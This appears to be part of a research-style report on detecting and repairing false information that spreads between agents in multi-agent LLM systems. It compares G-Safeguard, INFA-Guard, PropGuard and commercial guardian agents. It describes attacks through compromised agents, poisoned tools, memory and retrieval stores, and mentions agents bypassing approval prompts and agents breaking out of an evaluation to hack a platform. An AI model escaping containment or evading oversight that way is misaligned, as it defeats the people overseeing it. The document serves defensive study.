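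It would be safer to check an agent's evidence when its score is high than to remove the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that users of G-Safeguard could filter a risky agent's messages or send a warning instead of cutting its channels. In the council's case, a person who received the warning could open D's source and see that it was the manufacturer's own test.

### When all the agents share the same falsehood

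If all four agents find the content farm, they all report 45 percent and no reply stands out. They would probably agree in the first round and stop. If they kept talking, GUARDIAN could still give one of them the highest score, perhaps because of its writing style, but after that agent was removed, the other three would still report the false figure. Training on earlier rounds wouldn't help, because GUARDIAN would have learned to treat the falsehood as normal.

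Li and colleagues tested a similar case in the ARGUS experiments. They ran G-Safeguard on the same tasks, with two attacks that compromised a single agent and one that poisoned the retrieval store all the agents shared. The table shows toxicity without a defence and then with G-Safeguard.

| Model | Altered instructions | Altered tool | Poisoned retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.94 → 4.00 | 5.78 → 3.01 | 4.95 → 5.19 |
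| GPT-4o | 5.40 → 4.01 | 4.05 → 2.90 | 5.26 → 5.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.96 → 4.26 | 3.96 → 2.86 | 4.85 → 4.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.20 → 3.89 | 3.49 → 2.60 | 4.68 → 4.51 |

Against the altered tool, G-Safeguard reduced average toxicity to 2.84, almost as low as the 2.77 that ARGUS achieved by rewriting messages. But it didn't improve task success, which averaged 75.3 percent without a defence and 74.6 percent with G-Safeguard, compared with 84.1 percent with ARGUS. The loss of the isolated agents' useful work probably explains the difference.

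With G-Safeguard, average task success across all three kinds of attack fell by 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.1 for DeepSeek-V3, but rose by 1.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

G-Safeguard made almost no difference against the poisoned store, with average toxicity at 4.94 before and 4.95 after. This is probably because the agents drew on a shared source, so there was no single sender to isolate, though Li and colleagues didn't test this directly. G-Safeguard might cut off the first agent to repeat the false arguments, but the document would still be in the store when the next agent searched it.

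## INFA-Guard and PropGuard, which trace and repair the spread

INFA-Guard (January 2026) and PropGuard (May 2026) look for misled agents as well as compromised ones, and try to repair the group's work without reducing the number of agents.

### One compromised agent and two misled ones

Suppose the town council adds a cost analyst, so that five agents work in a chain: a planner, a researcher, the analyst, a writer and a reviewer. An attacker has taken over the researcher, which reports that the buses lose 45 percent of their range in winter. The analyst believes this and calculates that the council needs twelve spare buses. The writer puts that number in the report, but the reviewer hasn't read it yet.

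A defence that removed every agent repeating the falsehood would remove the researcher, the analyst and the writer, leaving no one to carry out the planner's plan or produce a report for the reviewer to check. But the analyst and the writer did their jobs properly, and would have produced a good report if they had been given the correct figure.

Removing only the researcher keeps those two at work, but the reviewer still receives a report with twelve spare buses. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, measured how much harm such misled agents can do. They let attackers spread false content for one round, then compared two defences, one that dealt only with the attackers and one that also dealt with the misled agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate under the narrower defence was 30 percentage points higher for attacks through tools and 11 points higher for attacks through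 memory.

### How INFA-Guard sorts the agents

INFA-Guard runs after each round of conversation. Like G-Safeguard, it turns messages into embeddings and passes them to a graph neural network trained on labelled attacks. For each agent, it combines the latest reply, the change since the previous reply and the average of all replies so far. It does the same for the messages on each channel.

Changes between an agent's replies should help to distinguish compromised agents from misled ones. A compromised agent usually argues for the same falsehood from the start, while a misled one changes its answer, for example from 25 percent in one round to 45 percent in the next. The network also has separate branches for earlier and later rounds because the falsehood spreads as the conversation goes on.

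Each agent gets two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being misled. In the training data, an agent is labeled as misled only if the attacker doesn't control it, it resisted the attack in its first answer, and it gave in later.

A misled agent must have picked up the falsehood from someone, so at least one of its neighbours should also be misled or compromised. During training, INFA-Guard adds a penalty for predictions that break this rule:

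$$P_{\text{inf}}\,(1-A)^2\,(1-M)^2.$$

Here $P_{\text{inf}}$ is the agent's probability of being misled, and $A$ and $M$ are the highest attacker and misled probabilities among its neighbours. Suppose the analyst's probability of being misled is 0.8, and $M$ is 0.2. If the researcher's attacker probability is 0.9, the penalty is 0.005. If it is 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.41, because no neighbour is likely to have misled the analyst.

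INFA-Guard applies similar reasoning when in use. When an agent looks misled but has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard dismisses the case as a false alarm if the agent is more than two steps from any suspected attacker and its probability isn't rising much. Otherwise, it relabels the most suspicious neighbour as compromised or misled.

It then replaces each compromised agent with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including its model, role, memory and tools. Misled agents stay, but a language model rewrites their latest replies. In the council's chain, the analyst and the writer would stay, but the researcher would be replaced by a second planner or a second reviewer, so no agent would look up the winter range. This mattered less in the experiments, where the agents all worked on the same question.

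The rewriting model was GPT-4o. It was instructed to give the correct answer as well as remove misleading content, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger model answering the question itself.

### How well INFA-Guard worked

Zhou, Lu and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, attackers argued for wrong answers to questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths). The tool attack used InjecAgent, a set of cases with malicious instructions hidden in tool output. The memory attack planted false passages in agents' memories. The table shows the share of agents that gave a malicious or incorrect answer after three rounds, in groups with randomly arranged channels.

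| Agents' model and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | Inspector | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CSQA | 59.3% | 31.7% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 41.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 18.0% | 6.7% | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool | 67.5% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, CSQA | 79.3% | 26.3% | 76.3% | 13.4% |
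| Qwen3-235B, MMLU | 58.3% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, GSM8K | 11.0% | 3.3% | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, tool | 14.3% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, memory | 44.0% | 13.3% | 34.0% | 8.7% |

On average, INFA-Guard reduced attack success from 43.1 to 10.2 percent. G-Safeguard, which cuts channels, reduced it to 16.0 percent, about four fifths of INFA-Guard's reduction. The two tied on school maths. AgentSafe, which restricts what data agents can share, beat both on the tool attack with Qwen3, with an attack success rate of 0.3 percent.

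INFA-Guard's lead over Inspector, the reviewing agent that corrects messages before others read them, depends heavily on the agents' model. On CSQA, Inspector came within four points of INFA-Guard when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but it barely helped when they ran on Qwen3. Both defences used GPT-4o to rewrite messages, so the stronger model alone can't explain INFA-Guard's lead. INFA-Guard probably does better partly because it also replaces the attackers, whereas under Inspector they keep arguing.

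Small differences in the table mean little because the tests appear to be small. Most of the published task success rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 questions per test.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues also ran the trained detector on larger groups without retraining it. With 20 agents and no defence, attack success rose from 15.1 percent after one round to 20.9 percent after three. With INFA-Guard, it was 9.1 percent after three rounds. With 50 agents, the rate after three rounds was 17.3 percent without a defence and 9.2 percent with INFA-Guard. The researchers describe the defended 50-agent group as "self-healing" because its rate fell from 10.2 to 9.2 percent between the first and third rounds, but a fall of one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

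The repair step made the largest difference of any part of INFA-Guard. When Zhou, Lu and colleagues cut channels instead, attack success rose to 12.9 percent and task success fell to 86.5 percent.

Other work suggests that removal can be good enough. *Among Us* (2026) describes systems of collaborating language models in which an outside supervisor disables or masks the malicious ones. This restored performance to 95.31 percent of its original level on average. But the malicious models had reduced performance by only 7 to 8 percent even in reasoning and safety, which were among the hardest hit areas, so repair could have done little better than removal.

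### How PropGuard finds the source

Rewriting the writer's message may remove the 45 percent figure but leave in the twelve buses. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by going back to where the falsehood entered, correcting it there and rerunning the later steps.

Like GUARDIAN, PropGuard first represents the conversation as a graph in which each agent appears once per round. A graph neural network uses only the text of the replies to give each one a risk score, and PropGuard picks the three highest-scoring replies as starting points.

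From each one, a tracing agent explores the neighbouring replies. It can read much more than the scoring network can, including the messages an agent received, its memory and the output of its tools. At each step, it either adds a neighbouring reply to the suspicious set or stops. In the council's chain, it might start from the writer's draft, then move back to the analyst's calculation and finally to the researcher's first message.

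The tracing agent is a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and it learned through trial and error on simulated attacks whose true path was known. For a suspicious set $H$ and a true path $Z$, its reward was

$$R(H)=\lambda_1\,F_1(H,Z)+\lambda_2\sum_{v\in H}\bigl(p(v)-\gamma\bigr).$$

$F_1$ measures how well the two sets match. If the true path has four replies and the agent picks five, three of them correct, $F_1$ is 0.67. In the second term, $p(v)$ is the risk score of reply $v$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty, so adding a low-risk reply reduces the reward. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms.

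GPT-4o-mini then classifies each suspicious reply as harmful or not, and identifies whether the cause of a harmful one was a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats harmful replies with no harmful reply before them as sources and repairs only those. It deletes planted passages from memory, discards corrupted tool output or ignores the old reply, then writes a new reply.

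Finally, every agent downstream of the source runs again in order. The council's analyst would recalculate the number of spare buses and the writer would write a new report, which would also remove the errors the false figure caused. This only works if the repaired researcher finds the right figure. If its tool returns the same bad web page, the new report will repeat the error.

### Two repaired conversations

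Yan and colleagues describe two conversations, each with eight agents, three of them compromised. In the first, the agents had to define the "appeal to joy" fallacy. The five honest agents all began with the right answer, but seven of the eight agents gave the wrong one after the second round, and all eight did after the third. The attackers' first messages had risk scores of 1.000 and the honest agents' had scores of zero, so PropGuard started at the sources. It repaired three of the 24 replies and reran the rest, and all eight agents then chose the right answer.

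The second conversation was harder. The question was whether light fixtures are a fixed asset (they are), and the attackers had false passages in their memories. By the last round, none of the three starting points, which were the highest-scoring replies, came from an attacker. The top two came from honest agents that were still giving the correct answer, and the third came from a misled agent.

The tracing agent recovered by collecting 20 of the 24 replies. The diagnosis step cleared only four and kept 16 as suspect, though at least three of those contained the right answer. PropGuard then identified all three attackers as sources, along with one honest agent whose first reply had been correct. It rewrote that reply too, but the new version was also correct, so the mistake did no harm. Still, PropGuard came close to redoing the whole conversation in this case.

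### PropGuard's results and what each part added

Yan and colleagues used similar attacks, but with the harder MATH problems instead of GSM8K. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. They trained the tracing agent only on random topologies, then tested it on random, chain, tree and star topologies. The table shows attack success averaged over all four.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
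|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 50.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% | 18.3% |
| MMLU | 45.6% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| MATH | 25.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% | 8.0% |
| Tool | 45.5% | 22.3% | 19.1% | 7.7% |
| Memory | 36.1% | 15.4% | 9.5% | 6.3% |

PropGuard had the lowest attack success in all 20 combinations of attack and topology. It also had the highest task success in almost all of them, though AgentSafe scored higher on tool attacks in a chain topology (96.7 versus 95.0 percent).

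INFA-Guard did much worse in these tests than in its own paper. Against tool attacks in random topologies, the attack success rate was 17.7 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the INFA-Guard paper. Over the whole table, it beat G-Safeguard by less than two points. Yan and colleagues appear to have applied each defence after three rounds of conversation. This timing would suit a method that rewinds the conversation better than one designed to step in after every round.

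They also removed or replaced parts of PropGuard, using random topologies:

| Version | CSQA | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PropGuard | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Tracing agent sees only the replies | 33.7% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| No risk scores | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
| Tracing agent without its special training | 26.7% | 14.7% | 16.7% |
| No separate scoring on replies alone | 25.3% | 12.7% | 14.0% |
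| No diagnosis | 24.3% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| Cuts off the sources instead of repairing them | 22.7% | 10.3% | 11.3% |

Access to messages, memory and tool output made the biggest difference. This fits the light-fixture case, where the replies alone pointed to the wrong agents. Always moving to the neighbour with the highest risk score gave 27.3 percent on CSQA, which was also worse than the trained tracing agent.

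The last row gives the fairest comparison between removal and repair because both versions of PropGuard locate the source in the same way. Repair reduced attack success by only 3 to 4 points but raised task success by 7 to 10 points. Even the version that cuts off sources had lower attack success than INFA-Guard and G-Safeguard in the same topology. Most of PropGuard's advantage in stopping attacks therefore came from finding where to intervene, while repair mainly preserved the agents' work.

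### Whether they would catch an honest mistake

All of these tests involved deliberate attackers, but the council's original researcher was honest and had read a bad page. INFA-Guard's training has no category for such an agent. The researcher isn't compromised, and it doesn't meet the definition of a misled agent because its first message already contained the false figure. The detector might still flag the researcher for arguing like an attacker, although it wasn't trained to flag such agents.

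The attack success rate hides this gap because it counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, 6.7 percent of answers were wrong after the first round without any defence. With INFA-Guard, the rate was 6.7 percent after each of the three rounds, and task success was 93.3 percent. The results would look like this if every agent got the same four of 60 questions wrong. INFA-Guard stopped the attack from adding to these errors but apparently did not correct the existing ones.

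PropGuard reduced wrong answers on MATH by two thirds. Neither G-Safeguard nor INFA-Guard reduced them by much, perhaps because most were the agents' own mistakes. Rerunning part of a conversation, as PropGuard does, gives agents a second attempt, which may correct ordinary errors along with planted ones, but Yan and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of error separately.

However, PropGuard's instructions for diagnosis would cause problems in the council's system, because they describe a clean memory as one that contains only the task and treat passages that other agents lack as a sign of poisoning. A researcher agent's job is to find such passages, so PropGuard could mistake the manufacturer's test results for planted text and delete them. An agent that invented a figure without a source would have a clean memory by this definition, and PropGuard would clear it if the agent's reasoning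 looked independent.

Deliberate attackers may also be easier to notice than agents that make honest mistakes. In the appeal-to-joy conversation, the attackers named the agents that disagreed and pressed them to change their minds. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, a safety filter, reduced attack success on CSQA in random topologies from 44.7 to 25.3 percent, slightly below the 28.7 percent with INFA-Guard. A filter like this may be reacting to the pressure in the messages, which a plain sentence about winter range doesn't contain.

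### New attacks, newer models and runs without an attack

INFA-Guard learns from examples, so it could fail when attacks change. In *OpenEvoShield*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this over 100 rounds of use. The attacks stayed the same for the first 30 rounds, a new variant appeared every five rounds until round 70, and the last 30 rounds used entirely new types. INFA-Guard was trained only on the first 30 rounds.

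| INFA-Guard's attack success | Familiar attacks | New variants | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| Tool | 2.1% | 20.3% | 35.8% |
| Memory | 6.1% | 25.5% | 42.3% |

INFA-Guard detected only 3.1 percent of the new attack types. The later attacks were also stronger. Without a defence, attack success on CSQA rose from 65.3 percent in the second phase to 73.8 percent in the third, so it still prevented some of the harm.

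The figures in the first column are identical to those in INFA-Guard's own paper, even though Zhang and colleagues ran their agents on a different model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite. They probably copied these figures, which would make the rise from the first phase to the second unreliable. They were also promoting a competing defence, and several of them worked on PropGuard, which they didn't include in the test.

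In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of INFA-Guard on two newer models, mostly against attacks that plant false notes in stored memory. They measured how often an honest agent retrieved a planted note and then failed its task. The table shows this rate without a defence and with INFA-Guard.

| Test | Qwen3.5-122B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.4% → 8.2% | 75.1% → 78.2% |
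| LongMemEval (long user histories) | 38.2% → 2.3% | 67.8% → 66.7% |
| AppWorld (choosing actions in apps) | 34.7% → 24.9% | 68.8% → 68.9% |
| CSQA | 37.7% → 35.2% | 28.7% → 24.3% |
| InjecAgent | 20.6% → 5.3% | 84.4% → 83.2% |

INFA-Guard helped a great deal in three of the tests with Qwen and hardly at all with Gemma. G-Safeguard showed a similar pattern, so the weakness isn't specific to INFA-Guard. Both defences monitor only the messages, so they can miss a false note stored in memory.

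Xiong and colleagues' defence, MAPLE-Guard, checks stored notes instead. It can intervene when an agent saves a note, retrieves it, moves it from private to shared memory, or reuses another agent's note. In a version of the AppWorld test with Gemma, using all four checks reduced the rate of harmful retrieval to 0.1 percent, compared with 21.6 percent when MAPLE-Guard checked notes only at retrieval. For the council, this result supports checking the report before it enters the shared store.

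After each task, MAPLE-Guard received feedback on whether the answer was correct, which a real system would lack. Without that feedback, task success in the same test fell from 88.4 to 67.7 percent.

Xiong and colleagues also ran MAPLE-Guard with no attack. Task success rose in seven of ten combinations of model and test and fell in three, with changes from −1.5 to +7.0 points. The published experiments on INFA-Guard and PropGuard did not test either defence without an attack.

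Such a test would be especially useful for PropGuard, which always starts from the three riskiest replies, even if nothing is wrong. The tracing agent is also told that missing a compromised reply is worse than including a harmless one. In a conversation without an attacker, only the diagnosis step could prevent PropGuard from rewriting a correct reply unnecessarily.

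## Guardian agents as commercial products

Companies also sell guardian agents, but they mostly use the term for software that controls what other agents may do. Such software can stop an agent from deleting files or emailing customer records to a stranger. It would probably not have stopped the false 45 percent figure in the town council's report, because the researcher was allowed to read the web page and message the writer.

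### What Gartner means by the term

IT Brew credits the technology research and advisory firm Gartner with coining "guardian agents". Ju and colleagues used the same term in July 2024 for an agent that corrects false facts in a conversation. Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer defines the term more broadly in Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, as AI systems that watch over other AI to keep interactions between autonomous systems and the real world secure and trustworthy. They can help people review content and monitor activity, or act on their own to redirect or block another agent's actions.

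This definition can include checking whether content is true. One of Plummer's examples is a guardian agent that reviews machine translations for accuracy before anyone reads them. But he mostly tells companies to watch behaviour, such as how data moves, who has access to it and which events trigger an action. The warning signs he lists are an event that nobody handled, a connection between programs that shouldn't exist, and a log file that breaks a rule. A report can contain a false number without producing any of these signs.

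Avivah Litan, another Gartner analyst, told IT Brew that guardian agents make sure other agents stay on track, follow instructions, resist hijacking and keep within limits. The council's researcher met all of these conditions when it passed along the 45 percent figure.

Gartner estimates that companies spend less than 1 percent of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents, and forecasts that this will rise to between 5 and 7 percent by 2028. Plummer forecasts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15 percent of "agentic AI markets" by 2030. Shares of company budgets and shares of markets may not be comparable, so the two forecasts don't necessarily describe one rising trend.

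Gartner also predicts that by 2029, guardian agents will let more than 70 percent of companies drop about half of the older security systems that protect their agents' activity. These are all an analyst firm's forecasts about what companies will buy, and the spending forecasts could come true even if the products worked badly.

Gartner also warns that guardian agents need supervision themselves. In a February 2026 market guide, Litan and other analysts wrote that without independent safeguards, supervisory agents "could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". According to IT Brew, the firm recommends monitoring guardians in real time and keeping timestamped logs that nobody can alter. If a guardian replaced a correct battery figure with an outdated one, such a log would let someone find the change and reverse it, but they would have to check elsewhere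 which figure was right.

### What Microsoft's Guardian Agents do

Microsoft announced its own Guardian Agents on 19 October 2026, in a post on the Microsoft Security Blog called *Agents are your newest insiders*. The title compares an AI agent to an employee with access to the company's systems, who could make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Guardian Agents are part of a larger set of controls. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes these controls through the example of an agent that processes expense claims.

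The expense agent first gets its own identity, separate from that of the employee who uses it, so the company can tell which of them did what. A feature called Dynamic Permissions then gives the agent only the access its current task requires, and only until the task ends. The agent can't gain authority that its user lacks, and the company can require a person to approve actions with serious consequences.

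Suppose the agent then opens a document from outside the company that contains hidden instructions, and tries to do something unrelated to expenses. Another feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, continuously assesses how dangerous the agent has become. It combines signals from identity systems, devices, networks, data and the agent's own activity, and accounts for how much harm the agent could do and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or company intended.

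When the risk rises, Dynamic Conditional Access reduces what the agent can do. It might remove the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. It can also narrow the data the agent can reach, restrict its network connections or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, it can isolate the agent or stop it.

The Guardian Agents investigate why an agent's risk has changed, then recommend or apply restrictions. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch, explains that people still set the security policies and the conditions for approval. Microsoft argues for automating the rest because security staff can't examine every alert when a company runs thousands or even hundreds of thousands of agents.

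Microsoft keeps access controls outside the model they restrict. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes Microsoft vice president Nadim Abdo as writing that a model should not be "its own security authority". This principle is sound because hidden instructions might cause the expense agent to approve a payment, but they can't restore a permission that a separate system has removed. The Guardian Agents are AI agents too, however, so misleading evidence could affect their decisions. Microsoft therefore surrounds AI with what it calls deterministic controls, which are fixed rules that give the same result however persuasive a message is.

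Human approval can also fail. Microsoft's *securing ai* page, in a summary of the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report, mentions tests in which approval prompts were ignored or were bypassed by a policy planted in an agent's memory.

It is less clear when customers could use the Guardian Agents, which extend a security platform called Project Perception. Microsoft (2026) renamed the platform Microsoft Perception and made it generally available on 17 November. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, lists five agents as generally available: a Recon Agent and four "blue team" agents, which defend against attacks. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* describes the four as sorting alerts, investigating attacks, writing detection rules and using threat intelligence. The release of these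 five doesn't establish that the Guardian Agents were also generally available by December 2026.

### Why permission is different from truth

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its sales ledger and email a weekly report to the regional managers. One week, sales are $1.2 million, but the agent swaps two digits and reports $2.1 million.

Suppose an agent's task is to email a report. It has read only data it is allowed to read, has written only to people it is allowed to write to, and has encountered no hidden instructions. An access control would let the email through. If an ordering agent then read the report and bought extra stock, that purchase could also be within its permissions.

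Microsoft's controls examine both the information that agents exchange and where it goes. But Help Net Security's examples of what they look for are sensitive data and untrusted instructions that could redirect an agent, and a wrong total doesn't fit either category. Dynamic Agent Risk also seems unlikely to treat a false report as drift from what the company intended when the agent's actions match its task so closely.

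A human approver could miss the mistake too. They might check the recipients before letting the agent send the email but never open the ledger.

To stop the report, something has to compare the 2.1 million with the correct total. Another fixed rule can do this, like the program Singh and Pawar used to compare figures from company accounts with trusted values. But a company can write such a rule only for facts it already holds in a reliable form. The town council has no record of the winter range of a bus it hasn't bought, so a checker would have to search for evidence and judge it.

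A content check has the opposite weakness. If the sales agent sent the correct figure to a competitor, a check on the figure would find no error, and only an access control could stop the email.

Agents can easily make mistakes in work they have permission to do. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* discusses experiments in which the results of long delegated tasks degraded, even when the models could run Python code and work with files. Microsoft cautions that the setup was simplified and doesn't represent products built for a particular job. Still, the results are a reason to check what agents produce as well as what they can access.

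Access controls can limit misinformation indirectly. A hijacked agent that spreads a falsehood may also do other suspicious things and lose its access as a result. Giving each agent its own identity also makes it easier to trace an error to the agent that introduced it.

Restricting where agents can save their work could also help. If the council let its agents read the retrieval store but not write to it, errors in this month's report could not carry over into next month's study of minibuses. However, correct reports would also stay out of the store unless a person added them by hand.

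### Why the products concentrate on access

Security companies have good reasons to start with access. According to the summary of the Digital Defense Report, four techniques made up about 90 percent of the attack activity that Microsoft observed on AI systems in its Azure cloud:

| Technique | Share of observed attack activity |
|---|---|
| Inserting malicious links | 52% |
| Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules | 16% |
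| Abuse of tools and agents | 12% |
| Abuse of identities and passwords or other credentials | 10% |

Limiting what agents can access and do should reduce the damage from many of these attacks. But the figures are a poor guide to how common misinformation between agents is, because they count only activity that Microsoft's systems recognised as an attack. They would not include an honest mistake like the council's, and they might miss a planted falsehood in polite language.

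The companies entering the market also come largely from security. Litan named CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Check Point as buyers of AI security firms that are moving into guardian agents. Cyera, a data security company, launched Agent Guardian in the summer of 2026. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series promoting the launch, opens with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident strongly supports containing agents but has little to do with whether their statements are true.

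Plummer's own examples are similar. In one, basic security flaws in an AI hiring assistant at McDonald's led to a leak of job applicants' data. In the other, the Flash Crash, automated trading agents reacted to one another's moves and wiped nearly 1,000 points off the US stock market within minutes. The crash is closer to the spread of a false claim, since each agent's output became another's input. But the agents were responding to real trades, so a fact-checking tool would have had no false statement to correct.

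### Products that check content

The guardian in Plummer's translation example does check content. It compares the translation with the original, so it could notice if the translator had turned 1.2 million into 2.1 million. But if the original already contained the wrong number, an accurate translation would repeat it.

Vectara introduced its hallucination corrector in 2025. The tool compares an AI-generated answer with the documents behind it and rewrites statements that those documents don't support. Like the translation reviewer, it can catch what Xie and colleagues call faithfulness errors, but not a false figure copied accurately from a source document, so it suits companies whose documents are reliable.

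The table sorts the products and Plummer's example by the question each one answers, and shows what each would probably do with the false sales report.

| Product or example | Question it answers | Sales report with the wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions | Does the agent need this access for its task? | Lets it through |
| Microsoft's Dynamic Agent Risk and Dynamic Conditional Access | Has the agent become more dangerous, and what should it lose? | Lets it through unless the agent also does something suspicious |
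| Microsoft's Guardian Agents | Why did the risk change, and what should happen next? | Has no change in risk to investigate |
| Translation reviewer | Does the translation match the original? | Catches the error only if the translation introduced it |
| Vectara's hallucination corrector | Do the source documents support the answer? | Can catch it if the ledger is among the documents |

A company that wants protection against both problems would need one product from the top half of the table and one from the bottom half. Because both kinds of product are called "guardian agents", a buyer could install one and wrongly assume that it checks facts.

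### How to read vendors' figures

A vendor's figures may also measure something other than accuracy. For example, Microsoft says that one of the agents in Perception can now handle about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical queue from Defender, its security software. That figure doesn't measure how many of the agent's verdicts are right, and the alerts concern cyberattacks rather than false statements.

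Rankings can mislead in the same way. Microsoft advertises on its Security Blog that Gartner named it a "Leader" in a 2026 ranking of platforms for managing AI agents, but a good platform for managing agents can still let a false sales figure through.

An independent tester could measure protection against misinformation by giving several agents an ordinary task and planting false figures in messages they have permission to send. The tester would count how many of these figures appeared in the final result, with and without the product. Some runs should contain only correct figures, including a few surprising ones, to measure false alarms. Earlier experiments with ARGUS, INFA-Guard and other research systems can't replace this test, because those systems judge agents by their messages, while Microsoft's controls rely heavily on signals about access and behaviour.

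## What checking costs in computation, delay and task performance

Every check uses computing power, and many delay the messages they examine. A check can also block correct messages or make agents less willing to cooperate.

### How the number of checks grows

Suppose the town council replaces its chain of four agents with six agents that all write to one another. Each agent can write to five others, so the system has 30 one-way channels. If every channel carries one message per round, five rounds produce 150 messages, and a checker that reads every message runs 150 times. The agents take 30 turns in total over those rounds, so the checker runs five times as often as the six agents combined.

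If each agent instead broadcasts one message per round to the whole group, the checker reads each message once and makes 30 checks. For $n$ agents and $r$ rounds, separate messages require $n(n-1)r$ checks and broadcasts require $nr$. Doubling the group from six agents to twelve raises the count from 30 to 60 with broadcasts, but from 150 to 660 with separate messages.

The computation needed for each check depends on how much the checker reads. Suppose each of the 30 broadcasts is 300 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A guardian that reads each message once reads 9,000 tokens in total. One that rereads the whole conversation before judging each new message reads 139,500. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would reduce the difference in price.

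Fact-checking tools can also multiply the work by checking each claim in a message separately. A tool might make one model call to split a message into claims, then two more for each claim, one to write search queries and one to judge the evidence. A message with three claims would then take seven calls, and 150 such messages would take 1,050, plus the searches.

The delay depends on whether the checks can run at the same time. If each check takes four seconds and all 30 checks in a round run together, five rounds take 20 seconds longer. If the checks run one after another, they add ten minutes. A checker could avoid the delay by letting messages through and examining them afterwards, but the writer might already have used the false number by then.

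### Checking fewer messages

Checking only the final answer takes the least computation, since it requires one check instead of 150. But correcting a false claim that late may mean redoing much of the other agents' work.

Another option is to watch only some of the channels. Watching one outgoing channel per agent takes 30 checks in the six-agent system. This is enough if agents send the same message to everyone. But if an agent sends a false claim to just one randomly chosen other agent, the checker has only a 20 percent chance of seeing it.

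A few checks can work well when the developer knows where errors enter. In Singh and Pawar's experiment with company accounts, checking only the researcher agent's output caught almost as many errors as checking after every agent. But they had planted all the errors in the researcher agent's figures, and a single check there would miss a mistake the writer agent made later.

In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues varied how many channels their corrective agent, ARGUS, monitored. Monitoring more channels generally improved protection but used more resources, and they warn, without giving figures, that too much intervention might even lower task success. In the main experiments, ARGUS monitored all but one channel. Leaving out that channel would save only five of the 150 checks in the six-agent system.

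A developer can also have a small model read every message and send only suspicious ones to a larger model. Suppose three of the 150 messages are false, and the small model flags 80 percent of false messages and 5 percent of correct ones. It would send about ten messages to the larger model. If a small check takes a twentieth as much computation as a large one, the total would be equivalent to about 17 large checks.

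However, the larger model never receives the false messages that the small one misses. If each model catches 80 percent of the false messages it receives, the two together catch only 64 percent. Setting the small model to flag more messages would raise that share, but the larger model would then have more to check.

### Published running costs

For each method, the table shows the model calls it needs, when the agents have to wait, and the tokens it uses per question. A blank cell means the value is unknown, not zero.

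| Method | Language-model calls | When the agents wait | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence warning that information may be unreliable | No extra calls | Never | |
| Verifier that speaks before a vote | One extra call per debate | Before the vote | |
| Fact-checking tool such as FacTool | Several for a message with several claims | Until the verdict, if it checks messages in transit | |
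| ARGUS | At least one per message on a watched channel | Before each watched message arrives | |
| G-Safeguard | None for detection | After each round | |
| GUARDIAN | None for detection | After each round | |
| INFA-Guard | One for each reply it rewrites | After each round | |
| PropGuard | Tracing, diagnosis, repairs and a rerun of later replies | After the conversation, while it repairs the replies | |
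| Debate among three agents | Up to 15 messages, plus any votes | Throughout the debate | 10,000–50,000 |
| Majority vote among three independent answers | Three | Until all three answers are ready | 900–4,800 |

G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and INFA-Guard run their detectors once per round, regardless of how many channels the group has. Zhou and colleagues describe GUARDIAN as efficient in its use of model calls, and removing an agent does save that agent's later calls. Zhou, Lu and colleagues call INFA-Guard highly cost-effective, which is plausible because it uses a large model to rewrite only the replies of agents it flags as misled.

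But the number of calls leaves out the work of training the detectors, which GUARDIAN continues during the conversation.

PropGuard can use a lot of computation when it finds a problem. In the conversation about the "appeal to joy" fallacy, repairs and reruns made the system produce all 24 replies twice, in addition to the tracing and diagnosis.

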